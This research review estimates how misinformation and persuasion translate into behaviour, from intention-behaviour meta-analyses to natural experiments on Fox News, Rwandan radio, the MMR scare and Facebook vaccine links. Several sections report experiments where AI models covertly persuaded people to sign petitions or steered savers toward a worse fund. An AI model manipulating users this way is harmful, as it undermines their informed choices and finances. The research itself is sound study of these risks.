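People often fail to do what they intend. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Intentions changed by an average of d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, just over half as much. If 30% of people would have acted anyway, an effect of 0.36 raises that share to about 43%. The share would rise to about 55% if behaviour changed as much as intentions.

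*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes two later meta-analyses of the same kind, one by Rhodes and Dickau on exercise and one by McDermott and others on exercise and healthy eating.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% |
| McDermott and others | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 64% |
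| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |

The ratios differ by a factor of two, and each could be too high or too low. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments with a statistically significant change in intention. Selecting studies by their results tends to exaggerate that change, which makes the ratio too low. But Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) yet changed behaviour by 0.20. Some programmes evidently change behaviour in other ways, such as by giving people confidence, so attributing the whole change in behaviour to intentions makes the ratio too high.

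The gap also depends on the behaviour. Conner and Norman report that changed intentions had more effect when people had more control over the behaviour and when researchers followed them for less than about 12 weeks, and less effect when the behaviour was a habit. Someone who asks a chatbot how many tablets to take tonight has full control and little time to change their mind, so the gap is probably small. Changing one's diet is usually harder, though the man in the bromide case kept it up for three months. Some false advice takes no effort to follow, such as when someone is wrongly told that chest pain can wait until morning and only has to stay at home.

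An estimate that starts from changes in belief needs a further discount, because false claims usually change intentions less than they change beliefs. Researchers who estimated the effect of vaccine content on Facebook started from intentions and applied a single discount. Applying a single discount to chatbots assumes that it is roughly the same for all claims and users.

### Petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. The two experiments included 14,779 British adults in all and used real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign one of the petitions without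 revealing that aim. In the control group, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also led participants in the first experiment to give the organisation an extra 8p on average from their bonus for taking part. In the second, the share who directed a 25p donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

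The persuasive conversations had less effect on a more tedious task. Participants in the first experiment could raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

Opinions changed much less than signing did. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve, that shift can raise the share of people above any threshold by at most 6 percentage points, yet signing rose by 19.7 points. Someone who had measured only support and applied Webb and Sheeran's 55% would have predicted a rise of about 3 points at most. That ratio is for intentions rather than support, but the prediction is still too low by a factor of six. The usual worry is that such predictions will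 be too high, because people say more than they do.

### Why a fixed discount fails

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, as would be expected if action were a fixed fraction of opinion change. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in their second, neither distinguishable from zero.

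A moderate link between opinion and action could easily have gone unnoticed, because the correlations are based on so few data points that they are very imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 combinations and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. Across Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the correlation between change in intention and change in behaviour was 0.57, which is barely outside the first interval and well inside the second. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

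The comparison between strategies is better evidence, because each was tried on about a thousand people. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures (16.2 points). The best way to get signatures was to let the model combine all the strategies (23.7), followed by helping people plan when, where and how to act (21.2). The strategies from which people said they learned more also changed opinions more, but there was no such pattern for signing.

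The conversations also affected different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore increase an action without creating any new believers. The formula for *a* misses this because it assumes that a false statement affects what people do only by changing what they believe. To include the effect on existing believers, write q₂ for the probability that a believer acts after the conversation, and keep q₁ for the probability that a believer would act without it:

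a = (b₁ − b₀) × (q₁ − q₀) + b₁ × (q₂ − q₁)

Suppose a chatbot's answer raises the share of readers who believe a useless supplement works from 30% to 39%, and that 20% of believers and 2% of non-believers would normally buy it. The new believers become 18 points more likely to buy it, which raises the share of readers who buy by 0.09 × 0.18, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the answer also names a brand and a dose, and 25% of believers now buy the supplement instead of 20%, the share rises by another 0.39 × 0.05, or about 2 points. An experiment that measured only belief would miss this second increase, which is more than half of the total effect.

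The man in the bromide case had already decided to give up chloride when he consulted ChatGPT. If the chatbot contributed to his poisoning, it probably did so by suggesting a substitute. Chatbots often give instructions, which may make it easier for users to act on beliefs they already hold, although the petition experiments didn't test that.

The participants were paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes very little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues say research should test whether the results extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination or dieting. The petitions also came from established organisations such as Save the Children, so the experiments don't measure how often people act on a falsehood.

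### Actions that involve money

In the study that compared AI models with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants the same choice with another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

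A changed belief can have a large effect on what people do that day and none a few months later. This fading limits the harm from advice that people must keep following, such as a bad diet, but not the harm from a single irreversible act, such as taking an overdose or missing a deadline.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested bad advice more directly. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers of virtual funds that tracked the same index. One provider was better however the market moved, but this was hard to see because it charged more than the other for one fee and less for a second. When a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider, the share choosing it was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people who got no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share choosing the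 better one was 29.3 points lower than among people who got no advice.

The 29.3-point figure is close to a direct measurement of *a*, because participants made the choice soon after the conversation and it affected their pay, leaving little room for a gap between intention and behaviour. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice didn't detectably weaken its influence. But the chatbot was instructed to sell a product, unlike a chatbot that makes a mistake. The comparison group also had no help, whereas a real saver might have used a fee-comparison website.

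A conversation's effect on behaviour depends on the type of action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question, while a control group read cards that were also slanted towards one side. On public policy, people who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to change their opinions in the intended direction and to agree to sign a petition for that side. But the groups didn't detectably differ in the share who donated to an organisation supporting that side. In an investment task, the groups differed in the share who staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, but not detectably in the share who asked to see a financial adviser.

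Some of the extra signatures may reflect changed opinions rather than a greater readiness to act. Akbulut and colleagues always offered people a petition that matched their final opinion, so anyone the model persuaded could sign only for the model's side. Even so, an estimate would have included an effect on action if it were based on petitions, but not if it were based on donations.

### Following everyday advice

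People ask chatbots for advice more often than they argue with them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people follow that advice. In July 2025, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most chose to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly selected control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

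Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the participant, such as their age and their answers to a questionnaire, raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People's stated intentions right after the conversation strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice.

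The 75.6% includes people who would have done the same thing without the chatbot, so it is not an estimate of *a*. Subtracting the control group's 59.5% doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-4o also gave that group advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, even when the subject was hobbies. The gap of 16 percentage points therefore compares people's willingness to follow advice about different sorts of action, such as asking for a promotion and trying a new board game. To estimate *a*, researchers would need to record whether a group with the same problems took the same steps without receiving advice.

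Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said. Some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. A 20-minute conversation can contain a dozen suggestions, and someone who adopted only the easiest could truthfully say they had followed the advice. The chance that a person follows any particular suggestion, such as a false one, is presumably well below 75.6%.

### Whether people are more careful when more is at stake

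Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to what is at stake. They had an AI model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main piece of advice was. Over 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, in both the advice group and the control group. If people were much more cautious about dangerous advice, an estimate of harm based on the average rate of following advice would be too high.

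The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. In the advice group, people were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, although the trend could be due to chance. People with very severe problems were least likely to follow it, but 62% still did. Most participants raised fairly minor issues, so "high stakes" may mean leaving a job rather than stopping a heart medicine. The trial suggests that people become a little more careful as the stakes rise, but not enough to protect them from most bad advice.

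Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, which few studies of chatbots' advice have done. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no detectable difference, and symptoms of depression or anxiety had worsened in similar shares of each group (about 6% to 8%). On average, then, the advice had no measurable lasting benefit or harm compared with a chat about hobbies. Participants had only one conversation, and a filter removed the worst advice.

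### How often the advice was harmful

The filter was a smaller AI model that the researchers trained on professionals' ratings of good and bad advice. It checked each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant saw it, and if the reply looked harmful, GPT-4o wrote another. When the researchers later reviewed the blocked replies, they judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one such reply. Allowing for chance, the rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.4%.

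Each participant had one conversation, so this is a rate per conversation, which is what *s* requires. But Luettgau and colleagues defined harmful advice by how far it departed from good professional practice, so advice could count as harmful without containing a false statement. The true rate may also be higher, since the researchers reviewed only the replies that the filter had caught. Professionals often disagreed about what was harmful. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health.

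The trial can't show how many people would have followed harmful advice, because the filter kept the harmful replies from participants. The advice that people did follow was mostly sound. Multiplying 0.96% by 75.6% to estimate that about 0.7% of conversations lead someone to follow harmful advice would assume that people follow harmful advice as often as they followed the advice in the trial. The experiments on petitions, donations and funds tested deliberate persuasion. None of these studies measured what people do after a chatbot tells them something false by mistake.

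Shekar's participants were about as willing to follow medical answers that doctors had doubts about as those that doctors rated highly, which suggests that people may not recognise false advice well enough to follow it less often than sound advice. They may still catch a mistake while acting on the advice, for example when a pharmacist questions a dose or a family member objects. This is more likely when the action is slow and public than when someone takes tablets alone at night.

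## What natural experiments show about false information and behaviour

Accidents of geography or timing have exposed some people to more false information than others. These natural experiments can give some idea of how people act after weeks of misleading broadcasts or a nationwide health scare.

Researchers need such accidents because people choose what they watch and read, a problem known as selection into exposure. Viewers who like a presenter who plays down a disease may already have been less worried about it, and might have taken fewer precautions without the programme. If so, researchers who compared them with everyone else would mistake the effect of their existing attitudes for an effect of the programme. Adjusting for age, income and politics solves the problem only if those factors account for the difference in worry, and researchers seldom know how worried people were beforehand.

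### Two Fox News programmes and COVID-19

*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) studied the two most-watched cable news programmes in the US, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. Fox News showed them back to back, and each had about 4 million viewers a day in early 2020. Until the pandemic, they covered similar subjects in similar ways. In late January, Tucker Carlson began warning that the new coronavirus was a serious threat. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March, the two programmes' coverage was similar again.

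In April, the researchers asked 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often or avoiding large events. Compared with viewers of other Fox programmes, Hannity's viewers had started four to five days later and Carlson's three to four days earlier. Against the same comparison group, Hannity's viewers were 11 percentage points less likely to have changed their behaviour before 1 March, and Carlson's were 12 points more likely. If the programmes caused the 23-point gap between the two audiences, *a* would be very large. But the survey relied on people's memories, and it couldn't rule out that the two programmes attracted different kinds of viewers.

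To separate cause from selection, Bursztyn and colleagues studied COVID-19 deaths in US counties using differences in viewing that came from habit, not from what people thought of the two presenters. Many people turn on the television at about the same time every evening and watch whatever their favourite channel is showing, so a Fox viewer who sits down an hour later than another may see Hannity instead of Carlson.

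Places where people watch late may differ in other ways that affect infection, such as how often people go to bars. Places where Fox is popular may differ too, for example in how far people live from a good hospital. The researchers therefore adjusted for both and relied only on the two in combination:

instrument = share of households watching television during *Hannity* (leaving out those watching Fox) × Fox's share of viewing at other times of the evening

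An instrument is a variable that changes people's exposure and that researchers assume affects the outcome only through that exposure. An example with four invented counties shows how this instrument works.

| | Deaths where people watch early | Deaths where people watch late | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox unpopular | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| Fox popular | 120 | 156 | 30% |

Late viewing is associated with 5% more deaths in counties where few people watch Fox and 30% more where Fox is popular. Hannity can't be the reason for most of the 5%, so the estimated effect of watching Hannity instead of Carlson is the difference, about 25 percentage points. Counties where Fox is popular have more deaths even when people watch early, but this doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the gaps between early and late viewing.

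With the real data, a one standard deviation larger preference for Hannity over Carlson was associated with 26% more deaths by 28 March 2020 and 38% more by 4 April. A week later the estimate was 33% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Many counties had few or no deaths at that stage, so these percentages can correspond to small numbers of people.

The timing is good evidence that the programmes' coverage caused the differences in precautions, cases and deaths. The difference in coverage peaked in mid-February, followed by the difference in precautions in early March, the effect on cases in mid-March, and the effect on deaths about two weeks later. A long-standing difference between counties is unlikely to produce that sequence.

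The main threat to the inference is that late viewing in places where Fox is popular might be associated with some other cause of infection. The instrument had no significant relationship with any county characteristic that Bursztyn and colleagues checked, including the 2016 Republican vote, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out strong relationships with income or with the share of residents who were black or Hispanic. Adjusting for such characteristics changed the results fairly little.

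The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the researchers adjusted for county characteristics but did not use the instrument, the increase in deaths was only 4% on 28 March and 9% on 11 April. They regard these figures as a plausible lower bound. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite mixed results from studies of Fox News as a whole. One found a significant effect of viewing on death rates, but in another the effect could have been due to chance.

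Infection also multiplies the harm from a delay. A viewer who takes precautions a few days late may infect people who have never watched Fox, who may then infect others. The researchers cite an estimate that measures such as social distancing orders could have prevented about half of the early US deaths if they had come a week sooner. By contrast, a chatbot's false answer about a drug dose usually harms only the person who asked or someone in their care.

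This study can't show how much harm false statements did. It compares two programmes, so part of the gap in deaths may exist because Carlson's warnings saved lives, rather than because Hannity's reassurance led to deaths. Also, for most of February, Hannity's failing was to say almost nothing about the virus, which is an omission rather than a false statement.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

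In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and claimed that Hutus had to attack first in self-defence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused.

The station's founders may have put its transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners, so comparing places across the country would mix the effect of the broadcasts with that of location. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages only with others in the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came largely from whether a hill happened to block the signal, and were unrelated to the other village characteristics that he checked.

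Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people in each of 1,065 villages whom local courts later prosecuted for violence during the genocide. Participation was 12% to 13% higher when the share of a village with reception was one standard deviation (23 percentage points) higher. Violence also spread from villages with reception to their neighbours. This spread added about 16,000 militia participants, compared with 6,000 added by reception in their own villages. In all, he attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station.

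A fairly small change in each listener's probability of acting can have a catastrophic effect. Rwanda's 1,513 villages had an average of roughly 4,850 people, or 7.3 million in total, and about a fifth of these people lived where they could receive the station. The 51,000 additional perpetrators therefore amount to 3 or 4 for every 100 people within reach of the signal, including children.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence. If the broadcasts led to more killing, fewer witnesses may have survived to testify, which would make the estimate too low. Radio reception could also have encouraged survivors to bring cases after the genocide, which would make it too high. To check for this second bias, Yanagizawa-Drott tested the government's station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less incitement and stayed on air afterwards. Its reception had no detectable effect on prosecutions.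 A household survey also found that women in places with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. People listened in bars and markets, and may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told people what he had heard. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that it predicted participation just as well. When two villages were compared, the model correctly predicted which had more participants 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

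Neither objection is strong evidence that the station had no effect. If people in villages without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than in reception, and the study's estimate is probably too low. An error could inflate the estimate only if it were related to violence in some other way, for example through where people built their houses. The prediction test is also weak. Differences between communes account for 72% of the variation in reception, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that a difference of that size changes participation by only about 6%, which is probably too little to improve predictions noticeably.

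Danning also cites Nyseth Brehm's comparison of whole communes, which found no association between RTLM coverage and killing. But comparing communes brings back the problem of location that Yanagizawa-Drott avoided by comparing villages within them. Straus's interviews with 210 perpetrators suggest that local people recruited most of them. This limits how much the radio could have done alone, but it could still have influenced 10% of participants, especially if some listeners then recruited their neighbours.

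Even if the 10% estimate is right, it measures the effect of everything RTLM broadcast, not just its false statements. The station also gave listeners accurate information, including that the government wouldn't punish people who killed Tutsis. It warned that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy, and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some broadcasts gave directions for finding particular victims.

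### The MMR scare

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism spread through whole countries, so researchers can't simply compare places that heard it with places that didn't. It became widely known in February 1998, when The Lancet, a medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and others describing 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents of eight of the children blamed the vaccine. Wakefield and his co-authors did not claim to have proved a link, but he told reporters that it would be prudent to give the three vaccines separately.

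*Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth; working paper 2008, journal version 2011) followed MMR uptake in 95 areas of England. Between the 1997 and 2003 figures, the share of children who had received the vaccine by their second birthday fell by about 11 percentage points, then recovered by about 4 points in two years.

Most of the fall in uptake came when press coverage was heaviest. The BBC's news website carried 15 articles on the controversy in 1998 and 1999 combined, but 20 in one quarter after coverage took off in spring 2001. In a regular survey, mothers' confidence in the vaccine fell and recovered along with uptake. A gradual social change would not easily explain both the sudden drop and the recovery.

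The 11-point figure still depends on a before-and-after comparison, which assumes that uptake would have stayed level without the scare. It also overstates how many children went unprotected, because official figures left out the single vaccines that some parents bought privately.

Anderberg and colleagues had a better comparison for measuring which parents reacted most. Uptake fell by about 10 percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among other parents. Both groups had heard about the scare, so this difference doesn't measure its total effect. The estimate comes from differences between areas, but a survey of individual families confirmed that better-educated parents were less likely to have their children vaccinated at the height of the controversy.

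Chang (2018), in *Information, education, and health behaviors*, compared US uptake of the MMR vaccine with uptake of other childhood vaccines. If parents were losing interest in vaccination generally, uptake of all the vaccines should have fallen together, whereas a scare about MMR should have affected MMR most. MMR uptake did fall relative to the others. The drop was about 2 percentage points in 1999 and 2000 in an early version of the study, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vaccinations of U.S. Children Declined after Publication of Now-Refuted Autism Risk*.

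But Chang also found that the controversy reduced uptake of other vaccines, and Anderberg and colleagues found the same among better-educated parents in England. When a scare also reduces uptake of the vaccines used for comparison, the difference in uptake understates the total effect. Counting only refusals of MMR would also miss part of the harm, since a false claim about one vaccine can leave children unprotected against other diseases.

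The fall was smaller in the US, perhaps partly because refusing the vaccine was harder there. British parents could refuse it without consequences, while American children needed proof of immunisation or immunity to certain diseases before starting school. Press coverage may also have differed, and the researchers used different methods, so the gap between 11 points and 2 isn't a clean measure of the effect of school requirements.

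The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism could still change behaviour years after scientists had refuted it. Tangvatcharapong (2024) studied a surge in American media coverage of the claim in 2007. Children whose parents were most likely to be affected by the news became 3.3 percentage points less likely to have had an MMR vaccination by the recommended age of 15 months, compared with children whose parents were least likely to be affected. This difference-in-differences method assumes that uptake in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so any other event that affected mainly the susceptible parents would bias the result.

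*Confirmatory Bias in Health Decisions* (Qian, Chou and Lai, 2020) found that negative information about the vaccine strengthened parents' biases more than positive information weakened them. The paper also reports that positive information online strongly affected decisions to vaccinate, but that the share of American children without the vaccine, which had fallen as studies refuted the claim, rose sharply again after 2004.

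*Misinformation left a lasting social divide in childhood vaccination* (Sjøgren, 2026) reports on a study of 1.2 million children born in Denmark between 1990 and 2011. In 1993, a mother linked the MMR vaccine to autism on a radio programme and set off a national debate. Vaccination rates kept rising, but more slowly among children of less-educated parents. The resulting gap of 2 to 5 percentage points lasted for decades. Neither Wakefield's 1998 article nor its retraction in 2010 noticeably changed it.

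The Danish researchers say that their study can't establish cause, and uptake could fall in every group without changing the gaps between them. Still, the false claim of a link to autism coincided with lower uptake mainly among better-educated parents in England and less-educated parents in Denmark. The same claim may therefore have different effects in different places, and data from one country are a poor guide to which parents in another will believe it.

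### An Italian court ruling

In 2012, a court in Rimini ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a child's autism and awarded compensation. News of the ruling spread widely online, and people in Italian regions with better broadband coverage were more likely to come across it. In *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, Madio and Principe (2019) compared how vaccination rates changed in regions with more and less broadband coverage, and found that the spread of the news reduced uptake of all types of childhood vaccine.

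This is another difference-in-differences study, and its weakness is that regions with good broadband may also have been changing in other ways, such as in education or trust in doctors. Italy has only about 20 regions, so such differences are hard to rule out. The ruling may also have set off a wider online argument about vaccines, in which case the estimate includes the effect of every other claim that parents read as a result.

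The false claim that parents read about also came from a court judgment, and many people would reasonably expect a court to have weighed the evidence. The study is therefore weak evidence about how people react to an anonymous post making the same claim.

### What the large effects have in common

In these cases, people mostly heard the message repeatedly, from a source they had reason to trust, and could act on it easily or immediately.

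| Case | Exposure | Source | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News and COVID-19 | Regular programmes over several weeks | A familiar presenter | Delaying simple precautions |
| Rwandan genocide | Broadcasts throughout about three months of killing | A popular station with government backing | Joining attacks without fear of punishment |
| MMR in England | Several years of news coverage | A medical journal and the national press | Refusing a free, voluntary vaccine |
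| Court ruling in Italy | News that spread widely online | A court | Not having children vaccinated |

Bursztyn and colleagues tested trust directly by offering about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and its rival MSNBC a reward for guessing a statistic about the economy or COVID-19. The viewers could choose a clip to help them, and about 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme over a straight news programme. Raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference, so people seem to rely on these programmes for facts even when a mistake costs them money. In Rwanda, listeners considered RTLM credible but were suspicious of Radio Rwanda.

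Three of the four behaviours in the table only required people to put something off or not do it. The fourth, killing, required them to act, but RTLM changed what listeners expected to happen if they took part or refused, and many attackers also hoped to loot their victims' property.

Information may have less effect when action is more dangerous. Danning cites a study by Crabtree and others that found no association between access to West German television and protests against the East German regime. The comparison with RTLM is loose, since West German television wasn't a source of false information in the same way. Danning also describes research by Adena and others, which found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong but reduced them where it had been weak. This fits the argument that persuasion depends on what people already believe.

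The pattern comes from very few cases, and researchers didn't pick them at random. They study a broadcast or a scare because something terrible seems to have resulted from it, while thousands of false stories that nobody acted on get little attention. The pattern also has exceptions. Much of the difference between better-educated parents and others in England had appeared before press coverage became intense, and the Danish gap followed a single radio programme, although people would have repeated the claim many times in the debate it started.

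These studies are strong evidence that misinformation can change real behaviour, but we can't use them to estimate *a* for one false statement. For a single false answer about a vaccine, the 11-point fall in England would probably be far too high an estimate. That fall reflects years of articles, conversations and official reassurances, which reached some parents many times and others hardly at all. Dividing the fall by the number of times an average parent heard the claim wouldn't help, because later repetitions may add much less than the first.

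## How researchers estimated the effect of vaccine content on Facebook

Researchers can also estimate the total effect of content by measuring how a single headline affects people and multiplying by the number who saw it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this for links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in a 2024 paper in Science. They studied the first three months of 2021, when the US was starting to vaccinate its population.

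### From 130 headlines to 233 million users

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments behind the estimate. In the first, 8,603 Americans each saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They reported how willing they were to have a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing the post. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The effect didn't vary significantly with people's age, gender, party or earlier intentions, but it varied substantially between pieces, and being false wasn't enough to make a piece lower intentions.

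De Saint Laurent and colleagues had found no effect from single headlines, but the two results are compatible. Under the bell-curve assumption, a fall of 1.5 points is only about 0.04 standard deviations, and their first experiment was too small to rule out a fall three times that size. Such a small effect on each reader can still matter a great deal when a headline reaches 50 million people.

The second experiment had 10,122 participants and tested 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggestion of harm or benefit to health consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers took that into account, it made no significant difference whether a headline was false, or whether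 it came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality site.

This finding let the researchers go beyond the 130 headlines they had tested. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links, which were all those about the vaccines that people had shared publicly more than 100 times. Facebook's data showed how many users had seen each link. The rest is multiplication and addition:

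average effect per user = (v₁ × e₁ + v₂ × e₂ + … ) / U

Here v is the number of users who saw a link, e is the link's predicted effect on each of them, and U is the number of US Facebook users. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) gives U as about 233 million and reports that 18,725 people took part in the experiments.

According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccines lowered intentions by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

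The smaller figure is easy to check from the 8.7 million views that flagged links received. If each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, as in the first experiment, the average drop across all 233 million users would be 8.7 × 1.5 / 233, or about 0.06 points.

### Why weaker headlines did more damage

A weak message can do more damage than a strong one. Suppose, for example, that two posts about a vaccine appear on a social network with 10,000 users.

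| Post | Fall in intention for each viewer | Viewers | Average fall across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about microchips | 3 points | 100 | 0.03 points |
| True story about a rare death | 1 point | 6,000 | 0.6 points |

The false claim is three times as persuasive, but 60 times as many people see the true story, so the true story does 20 times as much damage.

On Facebook, flagged links were also more persuasive per view, but they made up only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Unflagged sceptical links did less damage per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views as flagged ones, or over 400 million. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline was about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, a death US health officials were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the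 flagged links combined. MIT Sloan notes that the article acknowledged uncertainty about the cause of death, but most people who see a link on social media probably never read past the headline.

These results are easy to misread. AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a press release from the publisher of Science, describes the unflagged content as "46 times more effective at driving vaccine hesitancy". That ratio holds only for the total effects, not for individual links. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, told a UK parliamentary committee that exposure to one sceptical link lowered intentions by about 2% per user, but that figure is the effect of all the links together.

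Flagged content may also have done little damage partly because Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, so the 0.05-point figure doesn't measure what the same claims would have done without moderation. Fact-checkers also presumably missed some false links, so not all unflagged content was true. Still, the researchers attribute almost all of the effect to mainstream sites rather than fringe ones.

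Whether misinformation did much harm in this case depends largely on the definition. If it means links that fact-checkers flagged, it caused about 2% of the estimated fall in vaccination intentions. Van der Linden and colleagues also count misleading content, such as the Tribune headline, which implied without evidence that the vaccine had killed the doctor. On that definition, misinformation caused most of the fall. Allen and Rand similarly say in Scientific American that "fake news" in the narrow sense is only a small part of what causes false beliefs. Critics who think people exaggerate the harms of misinformation often use the narrow definition.

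The Facebook result suggests that an estimate that counts only false statements, as the term *s* does for chatbots, could miss most of the harm.

### From intentions to 3 million vaccinations

Allen told Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" puts the effect at approximately 3 million people who might have had the vaccine if they hadn't seen this content. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people. The estimate of 3 million therefore assumes that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. A conversion rate of 60% gives 3.2 million:

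233 million × 0.023 × 0.6 ≈ 3.2 million

That rate is close to the 55% in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, so it is a reasonable guess. But the petition experiments showed that such rates can be badly wrong for a particular action, and nobody measured the rate for these headlines. Getting vaccinated in early 2021 took more effort than signing a petition, because people had to become eligible and find an appointment. Some people who lost the intention to get vaccinated would never have acted on it, and others got vaccinated later because an employer required it.

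Multiplying this way also equates a fall of 2.3 points with 2.3% of users changing from yes to no. If the 2.3 points are a fall in the average answer on a scale, they could come from many people becoming slightly less keen, few of whom were close to refusing.

The evidence to Parliament gives a 95% interval of 1 to 3 percentage points for the fall in intentions. With a conversion rate of 60%, that would mean 1.4 million to 4.2 million missed vaccinations.

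*The difference between COVID-19 vaccine intent and uptake* (2025) compared people's intentions in 2020 with later vaccination rates in 46 countries. It reports that uptake ended up higher than intentions in countries with a lot of exposure to misinformation and lower than intentions in countries with little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that misinformation stopped many willing people from getting vaccinated, but it is weak evidence against Allen's estimate. Misinformation may already have lowered intentions by 2020, leaving more room for them to rise. Countries also differed in vaccine supply and in how hard governments pushed people to get vaccinated.

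### Whether the effects add up

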